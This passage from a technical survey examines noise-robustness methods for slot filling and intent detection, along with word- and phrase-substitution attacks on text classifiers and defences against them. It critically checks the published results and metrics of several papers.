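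People wrote this noise on request, although Liu and colleagues call it real. Records of actual use would not contain the clean version of each utterance, and reconstructing one involves too much guesswork. As in LAUG, the labels follow the noisy text. When "indian" becomes "in d and", those three words are the correct value for the food slot. When "a ticket for one" becomes "a ticket for me", the slot for the number of people is removed.

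### Nine augmentations and three losses

Text-level augmentation changes the words themselves. Feature-level augmentation changes the embeddings, which form a matrix with one row of numbers for each word.

| Augmentation | Level | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Text | Adds, deletes or replaces letters |
| Homophones | Text | Replaces words with others that sound the same |
| Word deletion | Text | Removes random words |
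| Word insertion | Text | Adds words that a language model finds plausible |
| Synonyms | Text | Replaces words using WordNet |
| Gradient perturbation | Feature | Shifts the embeddings so as to raise the loss |
| Token cut | Feature | Erases whole rows, so some words vanish |
| Feature cut | Feature | Erases whole columns, so every word loses the same numbers |
| Dropout | Feature | Erases single numbers at random |

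The model then trains on

loss = loss on clean utterances + α × consistency loss,

with α set to 1 throughout. Liu and colleagues tried three consistency losses:

- The augmentation loss is the ordinary slot loss on the altered copy, with its correct tags. This is plain data augmentation.
- The logits loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the tag predictions for the clean and the altered copy.
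- The representation loss is the mean squared difference between the encoder's vectors for the two copies.

Suppose a word has two possible tags, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in the clean copy and 0.6 in the altered one. The augmentation loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The logits loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. If the model gave the correct tag 0.6 in both copies, the augmentation loss would still be 0.51, but the logits loss would be 0, because it measures how much the predictions for the two copies differ, whether or not they are correct.

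The logits and representation losses compare the copies word by word, so they only work if both have the same number of words. Liu and colleagues did not use them with deletion, insertion or synonyms, which can change the length.

The augmentation and logits losses come from *NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020), which developed noise-aware training for named-entity recognition. *NAT* tested eight combinations of model and dataset, in English and German, on misspellings and optical character recognition (OCR) errors. Augmentation raised F1 on noisy text by 0.9 to 20.8 points and changed clean F1 by −0.3 to +0.6 points. The logits loss did slightly worse than augmentation on most tests.

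Their training noise was crude, with insertions, deletions and replacements equally likely, but training on the measured distribution of scanning errors was at most slightly better. A rough imitation of the noise therefore seems to be enough for single-character errors. Noise-SF shows whether this also holds for changes in wording.

### Results with an LSTM encoder

The LSTM model combines pre-trained word vectors with character embeddings. The table gives slot F1 with the augmentation loss, averaged over three training runs.

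| Training | Clean | Typos | Speech | Paraphrase | Verbosity | Simplification | Noisy mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8 | 64.3 | 82.1 | 88.1 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 |
| Random characters | 96.0 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 88.1 | 83.9 |
| Homophones | 96.0 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 82.8 |
| Word deletion | 95.9 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| Word insertion | 95.8 | 66.3 | 81.8 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
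| Synonyms | 96.1 | 65.9 | 83.5 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 86.8 | 81.6 |
| Gradient perturbation | 96.7 | 67.9 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 84.5 | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| Token cut | 96.5 | 70.9 | 84.7 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 83.5 |
| Feature cut | 95.9 | 66.7 | 83.0 | 89.9 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| Dropout | 96.0 | 66.4 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 81.7 |

Neither the augmentations nor the other two losses lower clean F1 in any of the 21 defended models. Typos reduce scores by far the most. Training on random character changes recovers 12 points, but the model still scores almost 20 points lower on typos than on clean text.

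The augmentations meant to imitate particular kinds of rewording don't imitate them very well. Word deletion, meant to imitate simplified requests, helps with them less than character changes do. Adding words lowers the score on wordy requests by 0.3 points, although it was meant to help with them. People keep the important words when they shorten a request, and they add whole clauses rather than scattered words when they ramble.

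Gradient perturbation and token cut do best among the feature-level methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that token cut beats feature cut and dropout, which blur the whole utterance, because it erases only some words. The model can then learn to infer a missing word's tag from its intact neighbours.

### Results with BERT

For the second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues used BERT-large to produce the embeddings. The table shows the augmentation loss for the text-level methods and gradient perturbation, and the representation loss for the other three methods.

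| Training | Clean | Typos | Speech | Paraphrase | Verbosity | Simplification | Noisy mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 84.4 | 87.7 | 82.6 |
| Random characters | 96.0 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 84.7 |
| Homophones | 95.8 | 72.3 | 85.8 | 90.2 | 82.4 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Word deletion | 96.0 | 68.5 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| Synonyms | 96.3 | 69.6 | 84.1 | 90.2 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 83.2 |
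| Gradient perturbation | 96.4 | 68.9 | 83.8 | 90.3 | 84.5 | 87.9 | 83.1 |
| Token cut | 96.2 | 70.9 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 88.8 | 83.6 |
| Feature cut | 96.2 | 68.7 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 83.1 |
| Dropout | 96.4 | 68.8 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 |

The table leaves out word insertion because its published row is identical to the synonym row in every column. Two different augmentations are unlikely to tie on six separate scores. The BERT results of Dong and colleagues have the same synonym scores but different word-insertion scores, with 90.5 instead of 90.2 on paraphrases, so the published word-insertion row is probably a copying error.

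Training on random character changes lowers clean F1 by 0.2 points. If the test utterances have one or two slots each, that is a difference of two or three slots, too small to distinguish from chance. The same training raises F1 on typos by 10.4 points but lowers it by 0.5 on paraphrases, 0.6 on wordy requests and 0.8 on simplified ones. Training on homophones lowers F1 on wordy requests by 2.0 points. For BERT, these defences may therefore do more harm on other kinds of noise than on clean text, and comparing only clean scores would miss it.

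Training on character changes raises BERT's mean score on noisy text by 2.1 points, but as with the all-capitals test, one kind of noise, here typos, dominates the average. Without typos, the mean rises only from 86.3 to 86.4.

Switching to BERT helps with rewording about as much as the best augmentation does. Undefended BERT scores 90.4 on paraphrases and 84.4 on wordy requests, while the LSTM with gradient perturbation scores 90.6 and 84.5. On typos, however, an LSTM trained on character changes scores 76.3, almost 9 points more than undefended BERT.

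### Damaged slot values and damaged context

Liu and colleagues attribute these results to where the noise falls. They argue that slot-filling models rely heavily on remembered slot values, so noise that garbles those values does the most harm. Training on random character changes then helps because it forces the model to use the surrounding words. Rewording mainly alters the context, and they suggest that small, continuous changes to the embeddings imitate this better than swapping words does.

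To support this account, they counted how many of the original slot values and context words each kind of noise had changed:

| Noise | Slot values changed | Context changed | Drop in LSTM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 38.5% | 62.6% | 31.5 |
| Speech | 27.9% | 17.4% | 13.7 |
| Simplification | 21.3% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Paraphrase | 19.7% | 52.6% | 7.7 |
| Verbosity | 17.8% | 39.9% | 13.6 |

The figures fit the first part of the account fairly well. Simplification changes more of the context than typos do, but it lowers F1 by less than a third as much. The two kinds of noise that change the most slot values also cause the largest drops.

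Verbosity is the exception. It changes the fewest slot values and less context than paraphrasing, but it lowers F1 almost as much as speech errors do. This is probably because the count includes only changes to the original words, not added words. Each added word gives the model another chance to mark a slot that isn't there, much like the fillers in the NATURE benchmark. In a test on SNIPS, appending irrelevant text to an utterance left every slot value intact but lowered F1 from 93.9 to 71.2.

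Because of a note by Dong and colleagues, it is unclear how training on character changes helps with typos. After describing their synonym replacement, they say that their augmentations avoid slot words. Several of their scores for random character changes are identical to those in Noise-SF, so the two papers probably share training runs. If the note also covers character changes, the model never trained on a misspelled slot value, and the gain on typos must have another cause.

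The claim about feature-level methods holds only for the LSTM. Gradient perturbation raises the LSTM's mean F1 on the three kinds of rewording by 2.2 points, but BERT's by only 0.1. Part of the LSTM's benefit probably comes from regularisation, as it did in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that rewording shifts BERT's internal vectors more than the LSTM's, and that consistency training makes BERT's vectors even less stable, but they test neither suggestion.

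### The recovery rate

A gain of 2 points is more impressive on paraphrases, which cost the LSTM 7.7 points, than on typos, which cost it 31.5. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a recovery rate, the share of the undefended model's loss under noise that a defence wins back. They call it the relative denoising rate and define it from the gap between clean and noisy F1:

rate = (defended gap − undefended gap) / undefended gap.

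With this formula, a successful defence would get a negative rate because it narrows the gap. Reversing the sign fixes that but doesn't reproduce the published percentages. For gradient perturbation on paraphrases, the undefended gap is 95.8 − 88.1 = 7.7 and the defended gap is 96.7 − 90.6 = 6.1. The rate would be (7.7 − 6.1) / 7.7, or about 21%, but the published figure is 32.5%.

The published figure follows the formula that Dong and colleagues had given a year earlier:

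recovery rate = robustness gain / (clean score − perturbed score of the undefended model).

Here that is (90.6 − 88.1) / 7.7 = 32.5%. The two versions differ by the change in clean score divided by the undefended gap, which here is 0.9 / 7.7, or 12 percentage points.

The version of the recovery rate used in the tables is better, because the other can give a defence a higher score for making the model worse. On SNIPS, the logits loss with random character changes lowered clean F1 from 93.9 to 76.3 and raised F1 on misspelled slot values from 55.7 to 62.8. The tables' version divides this gain by the undefended gap, which gives a recovery rate of 19%. Comparing the gaps with and without the defence gives 65%, mostly because the clean score fell towards the noisy one. The relative drop has the same flaw.

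Even the better version becomes unstable when the noise does little damage. Simulated speech errors cost the undefended SNIPS model only 3.6 points, so a defence that lowered F1 on them by 19.9 points has a recovery rate of −553%. Averaging the rates over several kinds of noise can also change which defence looks best:

| Training | Noisy mean F1 | Mean recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, random characters | 83.9 | 15.7% |
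| LSTM, token cut | 83.5 | 19.4% |
| BERT, random characters | 84.7 | 5.9% |
| BERT, token cut | 83.6 | 5.9% |

For the LSTM, token cut has the higher recovery rate but the lower F1. For BERT, the two defences have the same recovery rate, although character changes gain twice as many points. The LSTM loses about a quarter as many points on paraphrases as on typos, so averaging the recovery rates gives each point regained on paraphrases about four times the weight of one regained on typos. Average F1 is easier to interpret unless paraphrases are about four times as common as typos in traffic.

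### A larger clean cost on SNIPS

The absence of a clean cost with the LSTM does not carry over to SNIPS, where Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments. The undefended model had a clean F1 of 93.9. These are the clean scores of the defended models:

| Augmentation | Augmentation loss | Logits loss | Representation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 93.7 | 76.3 | 91.4 |
| Homophones | 93.7 | 85.1 | 92.5 |
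| Gradient perturbation | 95.4 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| Token cut | 94.8 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Feature cut | 94.8 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Dropout | 94.5 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

The augmentation loss lowers clean F1 by at most 0.2 points in these rows, and by 1.1 points with word insertion, which can be used only with that loss. The logits loss lowers clean F1 by 17.6 points with random characters and 8.8 with homophones. Logit pairing also lowered clean accuracy much more than augmentation did in the weather and alarm assistant.

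The augmentation loss trains the model on the correct tags for the altered copy, whereas the logits loss only penalises disagreement between its predictions for the clean and altered copies. The model can reduce that disagreement by improving its predictions for the altered copy or by becoming less certain about the clean one. The second outcome may be more likely on SNIPS, because it has less than a quarter as many training utterances as Noise-SF and its song titles and restaurant names are hard to recognise once their spelling has changed. Liu and colleagues kept the weight at 1 for every loss and dataset, and a smaller weight might have avoided most of the damage.

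TextFlint, a robustness-testing program, generated the noise on SNIPS. Training on character changes recovered 58% of the loss on TextFlint's typos, compared with 38% on the human-written typos in Noise-SF. The models and datasets differ in other ways, but defences may well look better when programs produce both the training noise and the test noise.

Combining methods helped on both datasets. On Noise-SF, combining character changes with token cut gave the highest mean recovery rate for the LSTM, 27%. On SNIPS utterances that had typos, synonyms and irrelevant text all at once, combining character changes with gradient perturbation raised F1 from 33.0 to 56.6, which is still far below the model's clean score.

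### PSSAT: new training sentences in the style of tweets

Dong and colleagues tried to replace random edits with wording that people might actually use. Their method, PSSAT, has four steps:

1. Take BART, a language model pre-trained to repair damaged text, and train it further on tweets with some of the words hidden. One version learns to restore single words. Another keeps the keywords of each tweet, which a topic model picks out, and restores the context around them. It can fill each gap with several words.
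2. Hide words in the slot-filling training utterances and let each version fill the gaps. When it rewrites the context, PSSAT treats slot values as keywords and keeps them. The new words get the tag O, and the others keep their tags.
3. Train a tagger on the original and generated sentences, and keep only those generated sentences for which it predicts the assigned tags.
4. Train the final slot-filling model on the original sentences and the ones that remain.

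For example, "i'll be leaving kings lynn after 13:15" became "i'm gonna leave kings lynn @ 13:15". Other results make less sense, such as "i am sorry for a hotel please", but the tags can still be correct.

The table compares PSSAT with simpler defences for the LSTM. Dong and colleagues left out typos, so the mean covers four kinds of noise. The second and fourth rows come from Noise-SF.

| Training | Clean | Speech | Paraphrase | Verbosity | Simplification | Noisy mean |
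|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| Undefended, Noise-SF | 95.8 | 82.1 | 88.1 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Random characters | 96.0 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.2 | 88.1 | 85.8 |
| Gradient perturbation, Noise-SF | 96.7 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 84.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| PSSAT without tweets | 95.9 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| PSSAT | 96.2 | 84.6 | 90.1 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

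PSSAT does not lower clean accuracy and raises the mean score on noisy text by 3.0 points. But its undefended model scores exactly 0.6 points lower than the one in Noise-SF on every kind of noise. Retraining would normally shift the scores by different amounts, so the lower figures may be a mistake. They also inflate the recovery rates. A score of 89.3 on paraphrases, which several augmentations reach, counts as a 21.7% recovery in PSSAT but 15.6% in Noise-SF. With the Noise-SF baseline, PSSAT's mean recovery rate falls from 27% to 23%.

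Gradient perturbation comes within 0.3 points of PSSAT's mean score on noisy text, scores higher on clean text, and needs no generated sentences. Dong and colleagues did not include gradient perturbation in their comparison. PSSAT's clearest advantage is on simplified requests, perhaps because tweets are short.

With BERT, PSSAT raises clean F1 from 96.2 to 96.4 and the noisy mean from 86.3 to 88.1. (The paper gives the undefended mean as 82.6, but that is the Noise-SF average, which includes typos.) PSSAT does better than simple augmentation did with BERT, and unlike random character changes, it improves the score on all three kinds of rewording.

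Removing the context version lowers the LSTM's noisy mean by 0.9 points, and removing the single-word version lowers it by 0.5. Removing the filter in step 3 lowers it by 0.6, so the filter evidently helps overall, even though it discards sentences that are difficult for the tagger, some of which might have been useful.

How to interpret the SNIPS results depends on whether the noise is labelled correctly. PSSAT scores 71.5 on what Dong and colleagues call homophones, while training with random character changes scores 75.8. But the score for character changes and most of the others in that column are identical to those that Noise-SF lists under spelling errors. If the column does contain spelling errors, it is unsurprising that training with character changes works better there.

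### Noise-BERT: restoring slot values and detecting noise

Zhao and colleagues were concerned that tweets have their own topics and biases, which might not suit other domains. In 2024 they pre-trained BERT on the slot-filling data itself, together with copies altered by a program at the level of characters, words and sentences. One pre-training task hides slot values and has the model predict them from the context. The other has it decide whether a sentence is clean or altered. The pre-training loss is

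0.6 × slot prediction loss + 0.4 × noise detection loss.

Fine-tuning then uses

0.3 × contrastive loss + 0.7 × (clean slot loss + perturbed slot loss).

The contrastive loss is much like Pan and colleagues', but uses altered text instead of perturbed embeddings. The perturbed slot loss comes from a gradient step on BERT's vectors.

Predicting hidden slot values should make the model depend less on remembered names. The purpose of noise detection is less clear, because it trains the model to tell clean and altered sentences apart, while the contrastive loss later trains the model to represent them alike.

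Zhao and colleagues did not test an undefended BERT model, so the table includes scores from Noise-SF for undefended BERT and for BERT trained on random character changes. It also includes PSSAT's published BERT scores and the scores Zhao and colleagues got by running PSSAT's code.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Speech | Paraphrase | Verbosity | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 96.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 84.4 | 87.7 |
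| BERT, random characters | 96.0 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| PSSAT, published | 96.4 | – | 85.6 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| PSSAT, rerun | 95.8 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 |
| Noise-BERT | 96.2 | 71.2 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 84.9 | 88.7 |

Noise-BERT beats the rerun of PSSAT on every test. Zhao and colleagues report leads of 5.2% on typos and 2.3% on wordy requests, but these are relative gains, equal to 3.5 and about 2 points. PSSAT's published BERT scores are higher than Noise-BERT's on all four kinds of noise they cover. The rerun is closer to the published results for an LSTM without tweets than to those for the full method, and Zhao and colleagues do not say which encoder it used.

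Noise-BERT gains 3.6 points over undefended BERT on typos, but about 1 point or less on each kind of rewording. Its clean accuracy is roughly unchanged. Training on random character changes gains nearly three times as much on typos and has a slightly higher mean score on noisy text (84.7 compared with 84.0), but Noise-BERT does better on rewording. The comparison is approximate because Zhao and colleagues don't report the size of their BERT model.

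Another discrepancy affects the ranking on typos. Noise-BERT reports a score of 64.7 for noise-aware training, hardly more than for an undefended LSTM. Noise-SF reports 76.3 for the same method with an LSTM, which would put it about 5 points ahead of the Noise-BERT model.

The earlier doubt about removing the gradient step, which supplies the adversarial loss, applies to the other ablations too:

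| Version | Clean | Noisy mean |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-BERT | 96.2 | 84.0 |
| Without contrastive loss | 93.2 | 79.7 |
| Without noise detection | 92.7 | 78.7 |
| Without slot prediction | 92.5 | 79.2 |
| Without adversarial loss | 91.5 | 78.1 |
| Without either pre-training task | 91.4 | 78.3 |

Every reduced version scores at least 3 points below undefended BERT on clean text, even though it keeps most of the defences. If each part contributed 4 to 6 points on noisy text, removing all of them would lower the noisy mean to about 68, but undefended BERT scored 82.6. More likely, the reduced versions scored poorly because they needed different training settings.

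### Whether extra data makes the comparison unequal

Unlike the simple augmentations, PSSAT uses a large pre-trained generator and a collection of informal text (tweets). Without the tweets, its mean score on noisy text falls from 88.1 to 86.7 with BERT and from 87.0 to 85.6 with the LSTM, slightly below the LSTM's 85.8 with random character changes. The generator, the two kinds of masking and the filter therefore bring little benefit over simple augmentation unless the generator has trained on tweets.

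This makes the comparison of methods unequal. A fairer test, which Dong and colleagues did not run, would give a competing model the same tweets, for instance by continuing BERT's pre-training on them before ordinary fine-tuning. If that model improved just as much, the tweets would explain the gain and generating new sentences would be unnecessary.

The extra data is less of a concern for someone building an assistant, since pre-training on the tweets took about an hour and they needed no labels. The relevant comparison would then be the best available result with tweets against the best without them.

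Noise-BERT uses no additional text, so its comparison with an undefended BERT is more equal in that respect. However, it trains on the same data in two stages and also on altered copies of that data, and some of its gain could come from the copies alone. Training an ordinary BERT on those copies, with the same number of passes through the data, would show how much the pre-training tasks add, but Zhao and colleagues don't report such a model.

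## Word and phrase substitution attacks that search for errors

Noise-SF contains one altered version of each utterance for each kind of noise and tests every model on the same versions. A model can do well on these and still fail on a synonym that Noise-SF doesn't include. Search attacks test for such failures by trying many small changes to each input until the model makes an error or the attempt limit is reached.

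*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) distinguishes general robustness to accidental variation in real use from adversarial robustness to changes crafted to cause an error. Search attacks measure adversarial robustness. Few users have a reason to craft a flight request that their own assistant will misunderstand, so these attacks are mainly a stress test for assistants.

### How a search attack works

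TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the documentation for an open-source attack library, divides an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method. A word-substitution attack on the intent of "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" might run as follows:

1. Hide each word in turn and query the model again. If the probability of the right intent falls from 0.95 to 0.60 without "flight" but only to 0.93 without "a", start with "flight".
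2. List possible replacements, such as the word's nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, or words that BERT proposes for the gap.
3. Discard replacements that make the sentence ungrammatical or move its meaning too far from the original, as judged by another model.
4. Insert the remaining candidate that lowers the probability of the right intent most. Stop if the predicted intent changes. Otherwise keep the replacement and go on to the next most influential word.

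This search is greedy because it never revisits a word. With K candidates for each of L words, it needs roughly K × L queries. Trying combinations of replacements finds more errors but takes far more queries.

### Accuracy under attack and success rate

Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model gets right both before and after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. In TextAttack's example, a sentiment classifier gets 157 of 200 film reviews right, and an attack that introduces typing errors causes it to get 128 of those wrong. The attack success rate is 128/157 = 81.5%, and accuracy under attack is 29/200 = 14.5%.

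Suppose the model gets C of N inputs right and the attack breaks S of them. Clean accuracy is C/N and accuracy under attack is (C − S)/N, so

attack success rate = S/C = 1 − accuracy under attack / clean accuracy.

This is the same formula as Cao and colleagues' relative drop, and it has the same flaw of giving a better score to a defence that lowers clean accuracy.

The flaw affects a real comparison in Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences for text classifiers. Under an attack called TextFooler, two defences scored as follows on news articles:

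| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 58.9 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 58.7 |

RanMASK has the lower success rate but also the lower accuracy, both with and without the attack. (The published success rates differ slightly from the formula because the benchmark measures clean accuracy on the whole test set and attacks only 1,000 of its inputs.)

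The number of queries is a third measure, since an attack is harder to carry out when a defence forces it to make more of them. But this number depends on the attack as well as the defence. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) notes that good attacks usually need hundreds or thousands of queries to produce one adversarial example, and presents a method that needs substantially fewer because it learns from earlier queries, both successful and failed.

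### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Before 2021, researchers tested each defence with their own choice of attack, synonyms and query budget, which made the results hard to compare. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT with three attacks: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. They used AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, and IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews. Every attack had to respect four limits:

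- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, measured as the cosine between their sentence vectors.
- Each word has at most 50 possible replacements.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

An average AG News article has 44 words, so the benchmark's limits allow an attack to change 13 of them and make 2,200 queries. An average IMDB review has 208 words, so the limits allow 20 changes and 10,400 queries. VinAI, a research laboratory, later used limits from this benchmark to test its own defence.

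The table ranks the defences by accuracy under attack on AG News, averaged over the three attacks. The undefended model's clean accuracy was 94.5% on AG News and 92.1% on IMDB.

| Defence | Method | AG News, clean cost | AG News, under attack | IMDB, clean cost | IMDB, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | Large embedding perturbations | −0.6 | 49.7 | −1.1 | 42.7 |
| RanMASK | Averages predictions over randomly masked copies | 2.8 | 44.1 | −0.2 | 25.3 |
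| Adversarial augmentation | Trains on examples from the attack | 0.1 | 41.6 | 0.2 | 14.2 |
| MixADA | The same, plus blends of examples | 0.2 | 37.7 | 0.2 | 12.7 |
| SAFER | Averages predictions over copies with random synonyms | 0.2 | 37.4 | 0.6 | 39.3 |
| InfoBERT | Embedding perturbations, extra loss terms | −0.6 | 36.8 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| TA-VAT | Embedding perturbations set word by word | −0.3 | 36.7 | −0.9 | 23.4 |
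| FreeLB | Small embedding perturbations | −0.2 | 36.1 | −0.9 | 24.7 |
| DNE | Trains on mixtures of a word and its synonyms | 0.6 | 33.1 | 1.7 | 27.2 |
| ASCC | Trains on the worst such mixture | 2.2 | 32.6 | 4.3 | 14.8 |
| PGD-K | Small embedding perturbations | −0.2 | 30.3 | −1.1 | 22.0 |
| Undefended | – | – | 23.3 | – | 7.1 |

Higher robustness doesn't consistently come with lower clean accuracy here. FreeLB++ has the highest average accuracy under attack on both datasets, and it ties for the best clean accuracy with InfoBERT on AG News and PGD-K on IMDB. ASCC loses the most clean accuracy on IMDB, yet its accuracy under attack there is among the lowest.

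The ranking below first place is unstable. Adversarial augmentation comes third on AG News and second to last on IMDB, even though it trains on examples from the attacks themselves. With 1,000 attacked inputs, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the five defences between 36% and 38% on AG News are effectively tied. Even FreeLB++ is not the best against every attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it scores 41.8%, below the original FreeLB's 43.9% and well below RanMASK's 49.5%.

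### Larger perturbations

FreeLB++ can move the embeddings farther than FreeLB can. FreeLB takes several gradient steps but pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds a small maximum length. Li and colleagues removed that maximum, so after t steps of size α the perturbation can be as long as t × α. They used up to 30 steps.

In a separate test on AG News, raising FreeLB's maximum perturbation length from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%. PGD-K's accuracy rose from 21.8% to 45.2%. This supports the earlier suspicion that the perturbations in Cao and colleagues' slot-filling experiments were too small to imitate word replacement well.

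Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy also rises with the maximum length, but for FreeLB it fell from 95.4% to 94.9%. Clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps, whereas FreeLB++ needed 30 for the best accuracy under attack. The defence does not reduce accuracy on clean text compared with the undefended model, but it is slightly less accurate there than the same defence tuned for clean text. Training with 30 steps is many times slower than ordinary training.

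### Defences that know the synonyms or hide the scores

Several defences need a list of synonyms during training. Earlier studies often gave the defence the same list that the attack used, which a real defender would not have. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters on AG News, by running each defence first with its own list and then with the attack's:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
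|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 → 93.8 | 31.8 → 46.6 |
| DNE | 93.9 → 93.4 | 28.7 → 44.9 |
| ASCC | 92.3 → 91.4 | 28.2 → 39.0 |

When defenders know the attackers' synonym list, it raises scores under attack by 11 to 16 points and lowers them on clean text by another 0.5 to 0.9 points. Even separate lists overlap. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appear in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' list includes 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

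A defence can also score well by hiding information that the search needs. SAFER and RanMASK make a prediction for each of many randomly altered copies of the input. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler is 31.8% when it averages the copies' raw scores and 78.6% when it counts their votes. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so replacing one word doesn't change the count, and the attack abandons that word even if the replacement has brought the model closer to an error. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores when testing such defences. Attacks on image models defended with logit pairing similarly stalled before finding errors that existed.

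### Rewriting phrases instead of words

*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduces PLAT, an attack that replaces whole phrases. It can turn "a flight" into "a seat on a plane", whereas word substitution can only make changes like "flight" to "plane". PLAT uses a parser to find phrases, hides each one to measure its influence, and starts with the most influential. BART then generates up to 5,000 replacements for the phrase, each at most three tokens longer than the original.

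PLAT replaces the usual similarity check with a check that a new phrase fits the correct label. Lei and colleagues train a language model for each class on texts from that class. A phrase passes if the correct class's language model assigns it at least as high a probability as every other class's does. Among the phrases that pass, PLAT picks the one that most lowers the attacked model's probability for the correct label.

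They compared it with four other attacks on a BERT classifier, using datasets including Yelp restaurant reviews and AG News articles. TextFooler and CLARE change single words, MAYA combines word changes with paraphrases of longer passages, and StyleAdv rewrites the whole text in another style, such as tweets or poetry. The table gives attack success rates. It also includes results against a Yelp model trained with TA-VAT for every attack except StyleAdv.

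| Attack | Yelp, undefended | Yelp, TA-VAT | AG News, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5 | 64.2 | 65.5 |
| CLARE | 97.3 | 92.5 | 68.0 |
| MAYA | 97.0 | 98.6 | 94.2 |
| StyleAdv | 90.1 | – | 79.6 |
| PLAT | 98.4 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

TA-VAT reduces TextFooler's success rate by 30 points and CLARE's by 5, but not MAYA's or PLAT's. It does make PLAT change more of the text, raising the normalised edit distance from 0.17 to 0.28. A defence that looks strong in a benchmark of word substitutions may therefore give little protection against rephrasing.

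The different query budgets make PLAT look stronger, though. Scoring up to 5,000 candidates for a single phrase could take more queries than Li and colleagues allow for a whole AG News article. Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. TextFooler succeeded against undefended BERT on AG News 79.6% of the time in their benchmark, but 65.5% of the time here.

Attack success counts also include texts whose correct label has changed. Lei and colleagues asked people to judge 100 successful Yelp attacks from each of three methods. The original sentiment survived in 77.1% of PLAT's texts, 53.5% of MAYA's and 49.8% of CLARE's. In one case, CLARE changed a complaint that the quality of the food had "plummeted" to say that it had "soared", and the model's switch to "positive" counted as an error. If the sample is typical, about 76% of PLAT's attempts and 48% of CLARE's on the undefended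 Yelp model caused real errors. For each method, fewer than 40% of the texts kept their full meaning.

### Separating the intents geometrically

*Improving Robustness of Intent Detection Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposes a defence specifically for intent classifiers. It rearranges the vectors that represent utterances, on the theory that attacks succeed easily when the vectors for different intents lie close together. Ordinary training does little to separate them once the classifier labels the training examples correctly.

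The method uses a similarity measure to pull utterances with the same intent closer together, and a geometric constraint to keep the anchors, one reference point for each intent, well separated. The paper derives the best arrangement of anchors from the overall probability of misclassification. It then enforces the constraint by optimising on the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

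*An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) had already combined compact classes with distant class centres outside language processing. A small calculation shows why distance should help. Suppose each intent has an anchor of length 1, the classifier picks the anchor that best matches the utterance's vector, and an utterance lies exactly on its own anchor. If the angle to another anchor is θ, the utterance's distance from the boundary between the two intents is

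sin(θ/2).

This is 0.26 for anchors 30° apart and 0.71 for anchors at right angles, so an attack has to move the vector almost three times as far in the second case.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, in which the smallest angle between classes sets a lower bound on the robust margin. That angle is largest when the K anchors form a simplex, where every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1). With two classes, the anchors point in opposite directions. With the 150 intents of CLINC, they are 90.4° apart, so right angles are almost the best arrangement.

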